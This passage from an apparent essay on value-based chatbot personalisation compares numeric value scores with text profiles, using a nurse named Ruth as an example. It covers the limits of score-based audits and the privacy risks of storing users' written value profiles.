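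There is also some evidence that scores work better when the chatbot receives only the ones relevant to the question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found this with both Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Giving the model a summary of all 19 scores produced a rank correlation of .214 with the user's values, while naming only the relevant ones produced .354. However, their system decides which values are relevant in the same way for every user, and they point out that one situation can raise different values for different people. A text profile could show which values a situation raises for a particular user. Most people might think Ruth's question is about care and tradition, but her profile shows that she also sees it as a question of security, because she worries about patients who feel they are a burden.

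Even with this combination, an audit on a few dimensions can't detect the errors that the text is meant to prevent. Suppose one answer advises Ruth to refer the patient to a colleague, and another advises her to say kindly that she can't discuss it. Both might score high on care and purity. If the chatbot ignored the sentence about referral in every nurse's profile, the published averages might not change. Auditors would therefore also have to read a sample of answers alongside the profiles used to generate them.

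That creates a privacy problem, which Sorensen and colleagues raise about text profiles in general. An employer could learn little from Ruth's six numbers, but could learn from her paragraph that she thinks life is sacred and would still refer a patient for assisted dying. She could lose a job at some hospices over either one. A company could store the text on her device and send out only the scores. It could ask for volunteers to share their text for the part of the audit that needs it.
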